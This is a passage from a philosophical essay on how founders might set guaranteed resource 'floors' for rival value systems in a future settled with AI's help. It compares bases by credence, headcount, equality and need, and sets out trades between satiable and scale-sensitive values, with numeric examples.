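Trade can fix this if people negotiate over several decisions together. In one of Lloyd's examples, a person evenly split between two theories has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. The first theory places most value on something available only now, and the second on something available only later. If each theory's agent controls half the money both times, the outcome scores 750 on each theory. If the first theory's agent controls all the money now and the second's controls all of it later,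 the outcome scores 1,100 on each.

But the answer then depends on which decisions people negotiate over together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a million dollars either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which not killing matters much more. When she treats the choices as a package, bargaining leads her to let the two die and fund work on extinction risk, so each theory determines the choice to which it gives more weight. If she takes the choices one at a time, neither theory's representative has anything to offer the other. A scheme that divides the floors now and the residual much later has the same problem, unless systems can trade claims on one for claims on the other.

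Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have since become a little more favourable to bargaining. In the published version of their paper, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better or worse than a suitable form of expected choiceworthiness.

### Whose credence?

J's credences determine how to divide J's money. But when many parties share a universe, somebody must choose whose credences to use, and that choice largely sets the floors.

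Floors could follow the average of everyone's credences. Suppose the 1% who hold total utilitarianism are certain of it and the other 99% each think it 5% likely to be correct. The average credence is then about 6%, which gives utilitarianism a floor of about 1.2% of all resources, six times its floor by headcount. The gain comes entirely from other people's doubts about their own views, so if everyone were certain, the average would be the same as the headcount.

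Averaging people's credences also favours zealots. A worshipper who honestly reports 30% credence in rival views gives them 30% of her influence over the floors, while a zealot gives them none. Once people know that floors depend on their answers, those with doubts have a reason to claim certainty.

The founders could appoint a panel instead, but they would need to explain why its opinions should bind anyone else. People who choose values for AI systems already face this difficulty, whether they crowdsource the values or train on people's feedback or a written constitution. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that none of these methods gives a controversial output enough justification or political legitimacy where reasonable people disagree about morality. A panel's credences would need both, so its members would have to know more about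 morality than the people they overruled and have those people's authorisation.

Lloyd (2024), in *Disagreement, AI alignment, and bargaining*, warns that an AI aligned with a particular target might pursue the values of only some people, and looks to bargaining for a remedy. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue for a parliamentary approach. Both ideas help only once the bargainers or delegates have starting positions, which somebody still has to assign.

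Floors based on credence can also change for reasons unrelated to a system's merits. Credences must sum to 1, so lowering one theory's credence may require raising another's, as *Accounting for Context* (2026) notes when discussing how credences might vary with circumstances. If the founders lost all belief in the tradition of worship and scaled up their other three credences in proportion, utilitarianism's floor would rise from 7% to 7.8% without any new argument for it.

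### Counting heads

Under headcount, each person counts once, so no panel has to judge which views are likely to be true. This fits the argument from Bostrom and colleagues that fairness requires giving part of the benefit to everyone exposed to the dangers of superintelligent AI. A pool of 20% contains four billion galaxies, or half a galaxy for each of eight billion people. People who hold more than one view could divide their portion among those views.

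Rare views get a small fraction of the pool, but how badly this affects them depends on what they need. A satiable view with a single adherent could probably be satisfied with half a galaxy, which on Ord's figures contains at least 25 billion stars. A rare scope-sensitive view gets almost nothing of what it could use, and a view with no adherents gets nothing.

Setting floors by headcount will worry an agent who is hedging more than it worries parties who want fair terms. The number of people who hold a view is weak evidence of whether it is correct; opposition to slavery, for example, was once rare. Giving total utilitarianism 0.2% when the agent's credence in it is 35% looks like a mistake to the hedger, but to the parties it may be just what equal treatment of persons implies.

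Counting people is much harder if future people are included. If the reachable stars could support $10^{35}$ lives, a count of those alive on the founding day would leave out almost everyone who will ever exist. But a later count would depend on how the systems had used their floors. Total utilitarians would use theirs to create as many happy people as they could, and might raise them as utilitarians, while preservationists would create nobody. The founders could avoid this circularity by fixing the count on a particular date, but that would exclude everyone born afterwards.

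The problem would be acute if some beings could copy themselves. Suppose the only utilitarian in a population of 100 is a digital mind. If it makes 99 copies of itself, utilitarians become 100 out of 199, and their floor rises from 0.2% to about 10%. Making all the copies share one vote seems fair on the day they are made, but less so after they have lived separate lives for a thousand years and come to disagree. By then, denying each of them a full vote conflicts with the equal standing of persons, which was the reason for counting heads.

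People may not even agree on which beings are persons. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* (2026), a paper published by Google DeepMind, predicts that disputes about AI consciousness will be deep and difficult to resolve, with some people growing attached to AI systems and others finding the idea absurd. It argues that society should handle the dispute through continuing public deliberation, which might uncover some common ground. This approach is sensible when a decision can wait, but floors take effect at the outset, so the founders would need at least a provisional answer before the deliberation was over.

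### Treating every system alike

Equal floors are the simplest way to stay neutral between views. If the founders shouldn't judge which systems are correct, and popularity doesn't make a system more deserving, they have no reason to give one a larger floor than another. They also don't have to assign credences or count adherents. Small systems get as much as large ones, and the worshippers' 5% doesn't shrink if their children lose interest in the tradition.

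Giving every value system the same floor can leave people with very unequal shares. In a world of eight billion people, 80 million utilitarians would share a floor of a billion galaxies, or 12.5 each. The 5.6 billion people who favour common-sense flourishing would also share a billion galaxies, or about 0.18 each. Anyone who thinks floors ultimately belong to people will find this hard to accept.

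A bigger problem is that equal floors depend on how the value systems are listed. Lloyd describes investors who divide their savings evenly among whatever funds a provider offers. They often put four fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and similar investors often put four fifths into stocks when those numbers are reversed. Lloyd considers whether splitting donations by credence might be a similar bias, and replies that the intuition for splitting by credence holds up much better on reflection. That reply can't defend equal floors, because they use exactly the investors' method.

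A philosopher might list three kinds of utilitarianism and a single entry for religion, while a scholar of religion might do the reverse. If both then applied the same neutral rule of equal floors, they would get very different results. A case that Newberry and Ord use against My Favourite Theory shows the size of the effect. Somebody has 90% credence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten varieties, and 10% in egoism. If the pool for floors is 20% of all resources, equal floors give utilitarianism 10% of all resources when it has one entry and about 18.2% when it has ten. Floors by credence give it 18% in both cases.

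Equal floors need a separate standard for when two views are distinct. This is true even if the founders defend equal floors as the credences of somebody with no evidence either way, because that person needs a list of views before they can spread their belief evenly over it. Whoever controls the standard has much of the power that neutrality was meant to remove. Equal floors also give systems a reason to split.

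### Floors sized by need

Another option is to give each satiable system enough to satisfy it almost completely. Let $v_i(s)$ be the value that system $i$ gets from a share $s$, as a fraction of the most it could ever get. With a threshold of 95%, its floor is the smallest share that reaches it:

$$f_i = \min\{\,s : v_i(s) \ge 0.95\,\}$$

Suppose a millionth of all resources is enough for each of common-sense flourishing, the tradition of worship and a modest form of preservation that would leave only our own region of space untouched. Their three floors would use 0.0003% of the total. The founders set aside 20%, so nearly all of the pool would be left over.

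The best argument for this basis is that it removes avoidable conflicts. Lloyd observes that if J had unlimited money, she could give both of her causes more than they could use, and her uncertainty about which to support would no longer matter. Similarly, a surgeon who could save five patients by killing one for organs faces no dilemma if organs are plentiful. The supply of galaxies is limited, but 20 billion is close to unlimited for a view that needs only 20,000.

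By comparison, the other bases give satiable systems more than they need. Flourishing's 8% by credence is 1.6 billion galaxies, and we assume it would get almost no benefit from more than 20,000. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a similar case in which a different George could spend his savings on a car or on saving a child's life. The common-sense theory he finds most plausible permits either, so that theory's representative has no reason to give up its share and no strong reason to keep it. They allow George to do either. A satiable system with a huge surplus might likewise give it away or leave it idle, and the other systems would have no claim to it.

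The formula fails for total utilitarianism. If value rises linearly with resources, achieving 95% of the value takes 95% of the resources. The founders could exclude such systems from floors, as epsilon-magnanimity does. They could also give utilitarianism the unused part of the pool, nearly 20% of everything, but that would reward a system for being hard to satisfy. If they do neither, they need another basis for its floor.

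The founders would also need to know how quickly each system's value levels off as its share $s$ grows. If $v(s) = 1 - e^{-s/k}$, where $k$ sets the scale, then reaching 95% of the maximum value takes about $3k$ and reaching 99% takes about $4.6k$. If instead $v(s) = s/(s+k)$, the amounts are $19k$ and $99k$. A system's advocates would have good reason to exaggerate its needs, and nobody could easily check. But when the amounts are this small, the founders can be generous. If a system really needed a millionth of the total, giving it a hundred times that would use a ten-thousandth.

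A floor measured as a fraction of all resources doesn't help when value systems need the same particular thing. Some people may want Earth restored as a paradise, while worshippers want its holy places and preservationists want it untouched. Their needs could all be modest and still conflict, because there is only one Earth among billions of galaxies.

### An equal base with a proportional part

The founders could also combine two bases. They would divide a fraction $\lambda$ of the pool equally and the rest by weight. If the pool is $F$ and there are $n$ systems, the floor of system $i$ is

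$$f_i = F\left(\frac{\lambda}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,w_i\right)$$

With $\lambda$ at one half, every system gets an equal base of 2.5%, and the remaining 10% follows credence or headcount.

| Value system | Half equal, half by credence | Half equal, half by headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Common-sense human flourishing | 6.5% | 9.5% |
| Total utilitarianism | 6% | 2.6% |
| Preservation of untouched nature | 4% | 3.4% |
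| A tradition of worship | 3.5% | 4.5% |

An agent who hedges by credence has a reason to use the half-and-half rule if they distrust their own credences. If J thinks there is an even chance that her moral judgement is worthless, and that she should treat all the theories alike if it is, the rule matches her doubt exactly. For parties with fixed views, the rule is more like a political compromise between treating systems equally and treating persons equally. Many parliaments and public funds divide seats or money in a similar way.

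The equal part makes the floors depend on the list of systems again, though only half as much. The choice of $\lambda$ is also somewhat arbitrary, and each system's supporters will argue for whatever value suits it.

With equal floors, the additive rule already divides a fifth of all resources equally and the rest by weight, so mixed floors make the scheme more proportional still. If credences are the weights throughout, the half-and-half version divides 10% of all resources equally and 90% by credence, and the worshippers end with 11.5%. Founders who mainly want to protect small systems in the final division would do better to keep the floors equal or enlarge the pool.

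### Choosing between the five

The next table applies the same four tests to each basis.

| Basis | Protection of small systems | Effect of how the founders count systems | Information needed | Who is hardest to persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Strong | Large | The list alone | People who hold popular views |
| Credence | Weak when credence is low | None if versions of a view divide its credence | Credences, and a reason to trust their source | Anyone whose view the source thinks unlikely |
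| Headcount | Weak, and none without adherents | None if versions of a view divide its adherents | A census, and a rule on who counts | Holders of rare scope-sensitive views |
| Need | Nearly complete for satiable systems | Small, because the floors are tiny | Each system's needs, at least roughly | Scope-sensitive systems |
| Mixed | Moderate, with a fixed minimum | Reduced in proportion to the equal part | The list, plus credences or a census | The same people as under each part, but less so |

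The parties can't avoid this choice by putting it to a vote, because a vote needs weights too. Suppose the adherents of each of the four systems support whichever of equality, credence and headcount would give their system the largest floor. If each person has one vote, headcount wins because the 70% who favour common-sense flourishing support it. If each system has one vote, equality comes first with two votes out of four.

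A parliament with delegates allotted by credence does no better. In paired votes, credence beats equality by 75 to 25, equality beats headcount by 60 to 40, and headcount ties with credence at 50 each. If a single delegate moved from utilitarianism to flourishing, headcount would beat credence by 51 to 49. Each basis would then lose to one of the others, and whoever set the order of the votes could choose the winner. Newberry and Ord consider such cycles a major theoretical defect of the parliamentary model.

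Need looks like the best basis for satiable systems, because it protects them almost completely and uses so few resources that errors in the list or in the estimates hardly matter. The choice among the other four bases mainly affects the scope-sensitive systems. An agent who is hedging has good reason to prefer credence there, perhaps with a small equal part in case the credences are badly wrong. Equality alone would make the floors depend too much on which systems are listed.

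When the parties' views are fixed, nobody's credences have the authority to set the floors, so headcount with an equal base seems more promising. Moving from pure headcount to the half-and-half version would raise total utilitarianism's floor from 0.2% to 2.6%. This increase and the other two systems' gains would come entirely from common-sense flourishing, whose floor would fall from 14% to 9.5%. But if a millionth of the resources nearly satisfies the adherents of common-sense flourishing, they would lose almost nothing they care about, and they might accept the lower floor in return for something that affects them more directly.

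## Do small floors satisfy values that care about scale?

A floor of 5% gives a typical satiable system almost all the value it could ever have, but gives a linear system only a twentieth. The gap comes from how value grows with $s$, a system's share of all resources. For a linear system, value is proportional to the share, so $v(s) = s$. For a satiable system, suppose that

$$v(s) = \frac{s}{s+h}$$

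where $h$ is the share at which the system reaches half of its maximum value. The table sets $h$ at one millionth, or 20,000 galaxies on Ord's count. This system is harder to please than the ones in earlier examples, which a millionth nearly satisfied.

| Share | Galaxies | Linear system | Satiable system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 0.0001% | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 200,000 | 0.001% | 90.9% |
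| 1 in 10,000 | 2 million | 0.01% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 million | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 20 | 1 billion | 5% | 99.998% |

A 5% floor uses 500 times the resources of a 0.01% floor but gives the satiable system less than one extra percentage point. The linear system gains almost five points, and would gain another five from the next 5%.

These percentages compare a floor with the best outcome a value system could have had. In absolute terms, a total utilitarian would consider a billion galaxies full of happy people far better than anything that exists now. A 5% floor should delight utilitarians who expected to get nothing, but it would give those who expected half of everything only a tenth of what they expected.

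*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) uses a stricter standard, calling a future "mostly great" if it has more than half the value of the best feasible one. A linear system therefore needs more than half of all resources, and must use them almost as efficiently as possible. By a linear system's measure, an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value. Two shares can't both be more than half, so no division can satisfy two linear systems by this standard unless the same resources can serve both.

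### Giving humans one part in ten thousand

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider a conflict between people and what they call super-beneficiaries, beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. Digital minds might qualify because, for example, they could run thousands of times faster than a brain or need much less energy. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, spending it on them would support 120 times as much life.

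Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. For a total utilitarian, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think C may be at least 90% as desirable as A from an ordinary human point of view, because digital minds would make the world much richer. By Ord's count, the human share would be 2 million galaxies, which is worth 99% to the satiable system in the table.

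Both sides have reason to agree on C before they know who will win. If A and B were equally likely, each side could expect only about half of what it wanted, whereas C gives each nearly all of it. Shulman and Bostrom add that C hedges against moral error, respects the variety of moral views, and may be the realistic outcome of bargaining.

But this is an argument for giving the small share to the satiable side. If humans took 99.99% and super-beneficiaries 0.01%, humans would gain hardly anything compared with C, and utilitarians would lose almost everything. The deal attracts utilitarians because the other side asks for so little, so it doesn't show that a small floor would satisfy utilitarians.

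The human floor should also be a fixed fraction that doesn't depend on population. Shulman and Bostrom describe how an equal basic income for every person and digital mind could fail. As digital minds multiplied, the payment would fall towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which could be far too little for a human. A fraction reserved for human flourishing would not shrink as they multiplied.

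Keeping the agreement would be harder than designing it. A utilitarian could always do slightly better by seizing the last 0.01%, and Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to outnumber and outpace humans. They suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement, but recognise that designing minds to consent may be objectionable, as it might be for parents to genetically engineer their children to have particular loyalties.

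### Why a floor is poor insurance for linear values

A linear system, like the linear parties in the contest between ten equals, is indifferent between a guaranteed 5% of all resources and a 1 in 20 chance of getting everything. A satiable system gets 99.998% of its maximum from the guarantee and can expect only about 5% from the gamble. It should prefer any guarantee of more than about 1,050 galaxies to the gamble, whereas a linear system would need a guarantee of more than a billion.

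Linear values can favour much greater risks than this. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction. If the utopia uses one of $10^{22}$ star systems as efficiently as possible, a linear view rates the gamble about $10^{17}$ times as highly. Anyone who accepts that ranking does not value a guarantee for its own sake.

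The two kinds of system can therefore trade certainty for risk. For example, total utilitarians might hold a secure floor of 5%, while worshippers with satiable values have only a 1 in 20 chance of winning the other 95%. The utilitarians could offer 0.1% of all resources from their floor in exchange for that chance.

| | Before the trade | After the trade |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarians' expected value | 5% | 9.65% |
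| Worshippers' expected value | 5% | 99.9% |

The utilitarians keep 4.9% for certain and gain a 1 in 20 chance of 95%, which adds an expected 4.75%. The worshippers give up a large prize they could hardly have used.

A complete ban on selling floors would keep people from selling them for too little, but it would also block this trade. A drafter could instead require each satiable system to keep enough for its needs and let it exchange the rest. A linear system has no point at which its needs are met, so its floor is more useful for trading than as protection. Its trustees may still be wary of gambling with the floor, particularly if they doubt the theory they serve.

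### Trading near resources for distant ones

Even two linear value systems can gain a lot from trade if they want different resources. *Stratified Utopia*, an essay that proposes dividing the cosmos into layers around Earth, distinguishes "mundane" values, such as raising children and partying at the weekend, from "exotic" ones, such as maximising total well-being. Mundane values mostly concern resources near Earth, while exotic values can be served just as well in distant galaxies, where most of the resources are.

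Let $x$ be the fraction of near resources that goes to exotic values and $y$ the fraction of distant resources that does. The essay gives the two sides these value functions:

$$U_{\text{mundane}} = 100(1-x) + (1-y)$$

$$U_{\text{exotic}} = x + 100y$$

If each side takes half of the near resources and half of the distant ones, each scores 50 + 0.5, or 50.5. If the mundane side takes everything near and the exotic side takes everything distant, each scores 100. Neither function has diminishing returns, so the whole gain comes from each side trading resources it values little for resources it values a hundred times as much.

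Two standard theories of bargaining lead to this outcome. Nash bargaining maximises the product of the two sides' gains, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same proportion of its largest possible gain. When bargaining starts from the equal division, each side gains 49.5 under both theories.

A small floor can have a similar effect. Suppose the exotic side starts with only 5% of the near resources and 5% of the distant ones, so it scores 5.05 and the mundane side 95.95. Nash bargaining still leads to the complete exchange, with both sides at 100. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the mundane side keeps some of the distant resources, so the exotic side ends with about 85 and the mundane side with slightly more than 100. Under either theory, a 5% floor gives the exotic side most of what it wants.

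Whether a small floor can satisfy values that care about scale depends on what the floor contains. If the exotic side's 5% consisted entirely of distant galaxies, that side would have nothing to offer the mundane side, which would lose by giving up anything more. Giving total utilitarians a floor far away from everyone else, as founders might want to do, would remove the utilitarians' best means of bargaining for more. Resources near Earth are much more useful in a negotiation, although their owners could also use them to make threats.

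The mundane side must also care very little about distant galaxies, but *Stratified Utopia* mentions people who want to be richer than their neighbours, and who may want more galaxies simply because somebody else has them. People might also come to care about remote places after long discussions with superintelligent advisers. The essay puts the chance of something like its layered future at about 5%. That figure is the product of four rough probabilities: 75% that resources go to whichever values care about them most, 50% that both kinds of value have comparable influence, 45% that they still want different resources, and 30% that the division lasts.

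The essay's moral case for the division is that exotic values would be 99% satisfied with 99% of the cosmos, and mundane values would be 99% satisfied with the remaining 1%. The essay also expresses some discomfort with one side taking nearly all the stars. That discomfort seems misplaced if mundane values are satiable, since their adherents would hardly miss the stars, but if those values aren't satiable, the 1% share is too small.

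### Linear systems that want the same galaxies

Trade helps linear value systems much less when they have incompatible uses for the same resources. If $s$ is one system's share and the other gets the rest, their values are $s$ and $1-s$. These values always sum to 1, so no exchange can benefit both systems.

In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought argues that mutual gains are especially unlikely between linear views that give future benefits full weight, because each view probably implies its own very specific best use of a galaxy. Deals between views that seem similar may even offer the smallest gains. For example, Annie and Bob both value worship but disagree about which god to worship, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie would probably gain more from a deal with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want the same resources for rival acts of worship.

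The same resources can sometimes serve two views. Forethought suggests that people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build a society whose members have plenty of both. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a contest between deep ecologists, who want to preserve ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to eliminate the suffering in them. Each side values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so an even contest is worth 50 to each. If the ecologists care more about the diversity of species than about the number of animals, both sides may value a compromise at more than 50.

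The gain from shared uses is limited when there are only a few parties. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) points out that two linear parties with equal resources can at most double their value by sharing, even if the shared use is nearly perfect for both. Two systems with floors of 5% could therefore each get the equivalent of nearly 10%. Multiplying value by 100 would require one use of resources that was close to ideal for 100 value systems, which probably doesn't exist. Goods that everybody values at least a little are an exception, because a large population can pool resources to provide them.

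Wealth can also turn a person with satiable wants into a competitor for the remaining resources. One of Forethought's examples uses a person who spends money on basic needs and on simulations of themselves. Leaving out a term for goods that everyone values, the person's utility is

$$u = \sqrt{x} + 0.025y$$

where $x$ is spending on basic needs and $y$ is spending on simulations, both in dollars. The first dollars go to basic needs, because they bring more utility there. An extra dollar of $x$ adds $1/(2\sqrt{x})$, which falls to 0.025 when $x$ reaches 400. From then on, the person spends every extra dollar on simulations and never has enough.

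A floor worth $400 would satisfy this person's basic needs but not their desire for simulations. So it matters when people bargain. Forethought notes that if people bargained today, those with preferences like these might get most of what they want from goods they soon have enough of. Once they were very rich, they would bargain as linear parties. Total utilitarians therefore have a reason to seek agreements about distant galaxies early, when most people would sell their claims for little.

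### An auction with bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models an auction of space after AI has rapidly transformed the world. The people with power are of three types. "Bodhisattvas" want to fill as much of the universe as possible with diverse and flourishing beings. "Rivals" also have linear values, but want something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched or filling it with copies of themselves. "Easygoers" have preferences with diminishing returns and might be content with a good future for humans in the Milky Way.

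The easygoers bid up the price of the Milky Way and nearby galaxies. More distant galaxies stay cheap, so the bodhisattvas and rivals buy nearly all of them. If there are $B$ bodhisattvas and $R$ rivals, with the same average wealth, the bodhisattvas get a fraction of

$$\frac{B}{B+R}$$

The number of easygoers makes no difference to how the distant universe is divided. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival, each group gets half of it when the population is large. In the invented case with four systems, suppose the total utilitarians (1% of people) and the preservationists (9%) have linear values and everyone else is easygoing. The utilitarians would get 10% of the distant resources from an auction, compared with 5.8% of everything under the additive rule with headcount weights.

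An auction works less well for bodhisattvas when there are many rivals. In the next table, each of the three types gets a floor of 5%, and the other 85% is divided by headcount. One person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva in every case. The last column shows the outcome if the easygoers then sell their distant galaxies and the other two types buy them in proportion to their shares.

| Frequency of rivals | Bodhisattvas' share from an auction alone | From floors alone | From floors followed by an auction |
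|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% | 5.01% | 50% |
| 19 in 10,000 | 5% | 5.01% | 49% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 27% |

Floors alone do better than an auction alone once rivals outnumber bodhisattvas by about 19 to 1. Combining the two does at least as well as either alone in all three cases, because giving each system a floor partly offsets the rivals' greater numbers. A floor would also help any other recognised system with linear values, however foolish, so the choice of which systems to recognise matters much more.

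The case with one rival in ten is plausible. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Forethought makes a rough guess about the proportion of altruists among people with linear preferences, which implies that about a tenth of people would have linear preferences of some kind. Forethought also warns that easygoers may come to want more resources if they reflect on their values, satisfy their other wants or find new ways to benefit personally from enormous wealth. It thinks a few highly motivated bodhisattvas no longer add much value once more than a tenth of powerholders are rivals.

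Floors also help when very few people hold power. Forethought estimates that bodhisattvas could be as common as one person in four or as rare as one in a million. If one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva, a group of 100 powerholders has about a 1% chance of including one. If rivals are equally rare, an auction gives bodhisattva values an expected share of about 1%. That share reaches 5% only when there are about 530 powerholders. A guaranteed floor would give those values 5% even in a group of ten. But the group would have to grant a floor to values that probably none of its members held, which seems unlikely unless they had agreed to it before taking power.

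### Values that level off only at a vast scale

A value system can have an upper limit and still get little from a floor. In the function $s/(s+h)$, the limit matters only if $h$ is small compared with the reachable resources. The next table shows the value of a 5% floor as a percentage of what the system could get from all reachable resources.

| Resources needed to reach half of maximum value | Value from a 5% floor |
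|---|---|
| A millionth of what is reachable | 99.998% |
| 1% of what is reachable | 84.2% |
| 5% of what is reachable | 52.5% |
| Everything reachable | 9.5% |
| 100 times what is reachable | 5.05% |

In the last row, the system behaves almost exactly as if it were linear. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many limited views would behave like this in practice. If a view caps the value of the whole universe, humanity's part may be too small to affect how quickly returns diminish. The universe is probably much larger than the region we can observe, and may contain many alien civilisations. Suppose a view would reach half its maximum with a millionth of our reachable resources, but aliens had already used 100 times our reachable resources well. A 5% floor would then add only 5.05% of what humans could add with everything they can reach.

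To avoid this, a view could apply the limit to the difference humanity makes, whatever happens elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can imply rejecting a gamble that gives at least as good a chance as the alternative of reaching every level of total value. They conclude that few plausible moral theories are easy to satisfy.

An agent hedging between moral theories should take this conclusion seriously, because it suggests that a small floor would adequately protect only a few of them. Parties with settled values have less reason to worry. If most people would be content with a comfortable future near Earth, a small floor will satisfy them whether or not their values form a tidy theory.

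Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, gives an independent reason for a limit. Most theories that add up well-being imply that the best future would consist of endless copies of whichever life produced the most well-being per unit of resources. MacAskill thinks such a future would be impoverished. He compares all possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and those nearby, and the light levels off as similar experiences accumulate, so on his view a billion different joys are better than a billion copies of one.

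A simplified version has nine types of experience. A type that receives an amount $x$ of well-being has brightness $x/(x+1)$, the same shape as the satiable function used above. The total value cannot exceed 9, and copies of a single experience cannot raise it above 6. The full theory would need at least trillions of trillions of types, and value would grow almost linearly until there were very large numbers of similar experiences.

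Whether a 5% floor would satisfy this system depends on how much of the wheel the reachable universe could light up. Suppose that all reachable resources, spread evenly, could bring every type to $x = 20$. A 5% floor would bring every type to $x = 1$ and achieve 52.5% of the value available. If everything reachable could only bring the types to $x = 1$, the floor would achieve 9.5%. Forethought also offers a brightness function that stays close to linear for longer:

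$$\varphi(x) = \frac{x}{(1+x^k)^{1/k}}$$

With $k = 10$, the same two floors would achieve 93.3% and 5.4%, so the results depend heavily on the shape of the curve. The draft gives no estimate of how many resources would saturate the wheel, and without one, founders could not size this system's floor by need.

### Fractions or fixed quantities

The floors so far have been fractions of a known total, but nobody can be sure how many resources people will be able to reach. LessWrong's *Astronomical Waste* page explains that "astronomical waste" is Bostrom's term for the value lost by leaving the universe unsettled. In 2014, LessWrong writer Wei Dai asked whether the potential waste in our universe is too small to care about. His later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste* restates the argument that, before learning the size of our universe, total utilitarians should have traded influence in small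 universes for influence in much larger ones. If our universe is small, perhaps they should act as though they had made that trade.

To see why both sides would have agreed, suppose people thought it equally likely that they could reach 20 billion galaxies or a million times as many. Total utilitarians and supporters of common-sense flourishing each have a floor of 5%. The utilitarians offer their entire floor if the universe turns out to be small, in exchange for another 0.1% of all resources if it turns out to be large. They risk a billion galaxies for an equal chance of gaining 20 trillion. The supporters of common-sense flourishing double their floor in the small universe and still have 980 trillion galaxies in the large one, far more than they need.

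If the universe then proved to be small, the utilitarians would have no floor left. It is much less clear that they should give up their floor when nobody actually made the deal. Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument for various reasons. An obvious one is that the other side never promised anything in return, and there is no agreed way to work out the terms of an imaginary contract. But people could make real contracts about whatever remains uncertain, such as the behaviour of dark energy or the presence of aliens.

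Aliens alone could greatly change the total. *Stratified Utopia* cites a model by the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues in which expanding alien civilisations would leave humanity with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. The table shows what floors would then be worth to a satiable system that reaches half its maximum value with 20,000 galaxies and 95% with 380,000.

| Reachable galaxies | Value from a floor of a millionth | Value from a 5% floor | Cost of a fixed floor of 380,000 galaxies |
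|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 50% | 99.998% | 0.0019% of the total |
| 30 million | 0.15% | 98.7% | 1.3% of the total |
| 100,000 | 0.0005% | 20% | More than the total |

A small fractional floor shrinks with the total, so it could leave a satiable value system without enough when resources are scarcest. A fixed quantity protects such a system much better, as long as the total is large enough to supply it.

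A linear system is better off with a fraction of all resources than with a fixed amount. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the universe humans might affect was more than a billion times larger than people had thought. If utilitarians had already accepted a fixed number of galaxies, their fraction of the total would have fallen by a factor of more than a billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this example to argue against comparing moral theories by scoring extinction as 0 and the best feasible future as 1. Under that method, discovering that the best future could be bigger gives a linear theory less weight in choices between outcomes of a known size, which they consider absurd.

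The founders could offer each system a choice between a fixed claim and a fractional floor. Fixed claims would be met first, as debts are when a company divides its assets, and the fractional floors would apply to what was left. A cap could limit fixed claims to half of the total. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the total is 20 billion galaxies and a 10% chance that it is only 100,000. A 5% floor gives a satiable system an expected value of about 92%. If it is the only system with a fixed claim, set at 2 million galaxies and subject to the cap, its expected value is about 96%. When the total is large, that claim takes up only 0.01% of it, the same as the human share in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C.

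Letting systems choose would also reveal something about their values, because a linear system would have little reason to take 2 million galaxies when it could have 5% of 20 billion. The arrangement works less well when there are many claimants. If a thousand satiable systems each had a claim to 2 million galaxies, they would take 10% of 20 billion. In a universe with only 30 million reachable galaxies, the cap would leave each of them 15,000, enough for about 43% of its maximum value, and each additional system would reduce that share.

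## Do floors reward value systems for splitting?

Equal floors reward splitting because each value system on the list gets its own floor. If adherents present one value system as several, it gains resources at the others' expense without gaining an adherent or a better argument. Floors that scale with credence or headcount avoid this problem, but people can inflate a headcount by making copies of themselves. To block splitting, the founders have to decide when two views count as one, and philosophers disagree about how to do that.

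### One value system or two

MacAskill and colleagues object that a theory can lose under My Favourite Theory if it is counted as two. A political party can lose in a similar way when its voters divide between two candidates. Equal floors have the opposite bias, since a theory counted as two gets twice the guaranteed share. In both cases, the result depends on a decision about counting that seems to have no moral importance.

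Gustafsson and Torpman's test separates any two theories that might ever disagree about a choice, so it would produce a very long list of floors. Hardly any two people would agree about every possible use of 20 billion galaxies, so nearly all of the eight billion people alive would have their own value system. If the founders divided a pool of 20% equally among eight billion systems, each would get half a galaxy, the same as each person would get under headcount floors. With a test this fine, equal floors for systems would therefore amount to equal floors for people, and floors of 5% would be impossible.

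Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers the objection that such a fine test lets a theory with 2% credence prevail over 98 similar rivals. Gustafsson argues that the objection must rest on one of two ideas. The first is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, but that rule can lead them through a cycle of choices that leaves them worse off. The second is that the 98 rivals belong together, but then there is a correct way to group theories, and an agent with a favourite theory can use it too. Gustafsson has since given up the favourite-theory rule for a different reason. It can recommend a plan with a lower expected value than some alternative on every theory the agent takes seriously.

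The reply about grouping also applies to floors. Anyone who feels that three sects of utilitarians shouldn't get three floors is relying on some standard for grouping views, and the founders would have to write that standard down. The philosopher Christian Tarsney suggests a coarse standard that groups theories whose values can be compared on a common scale. This would make splitting harder, but it might group views with opposing aims. A total utilitarian and someone who cares only about preventing suffering could both measure outcomes in well-being, yet the utilitarian would fill a galaxy with people and the other would leave it empty.

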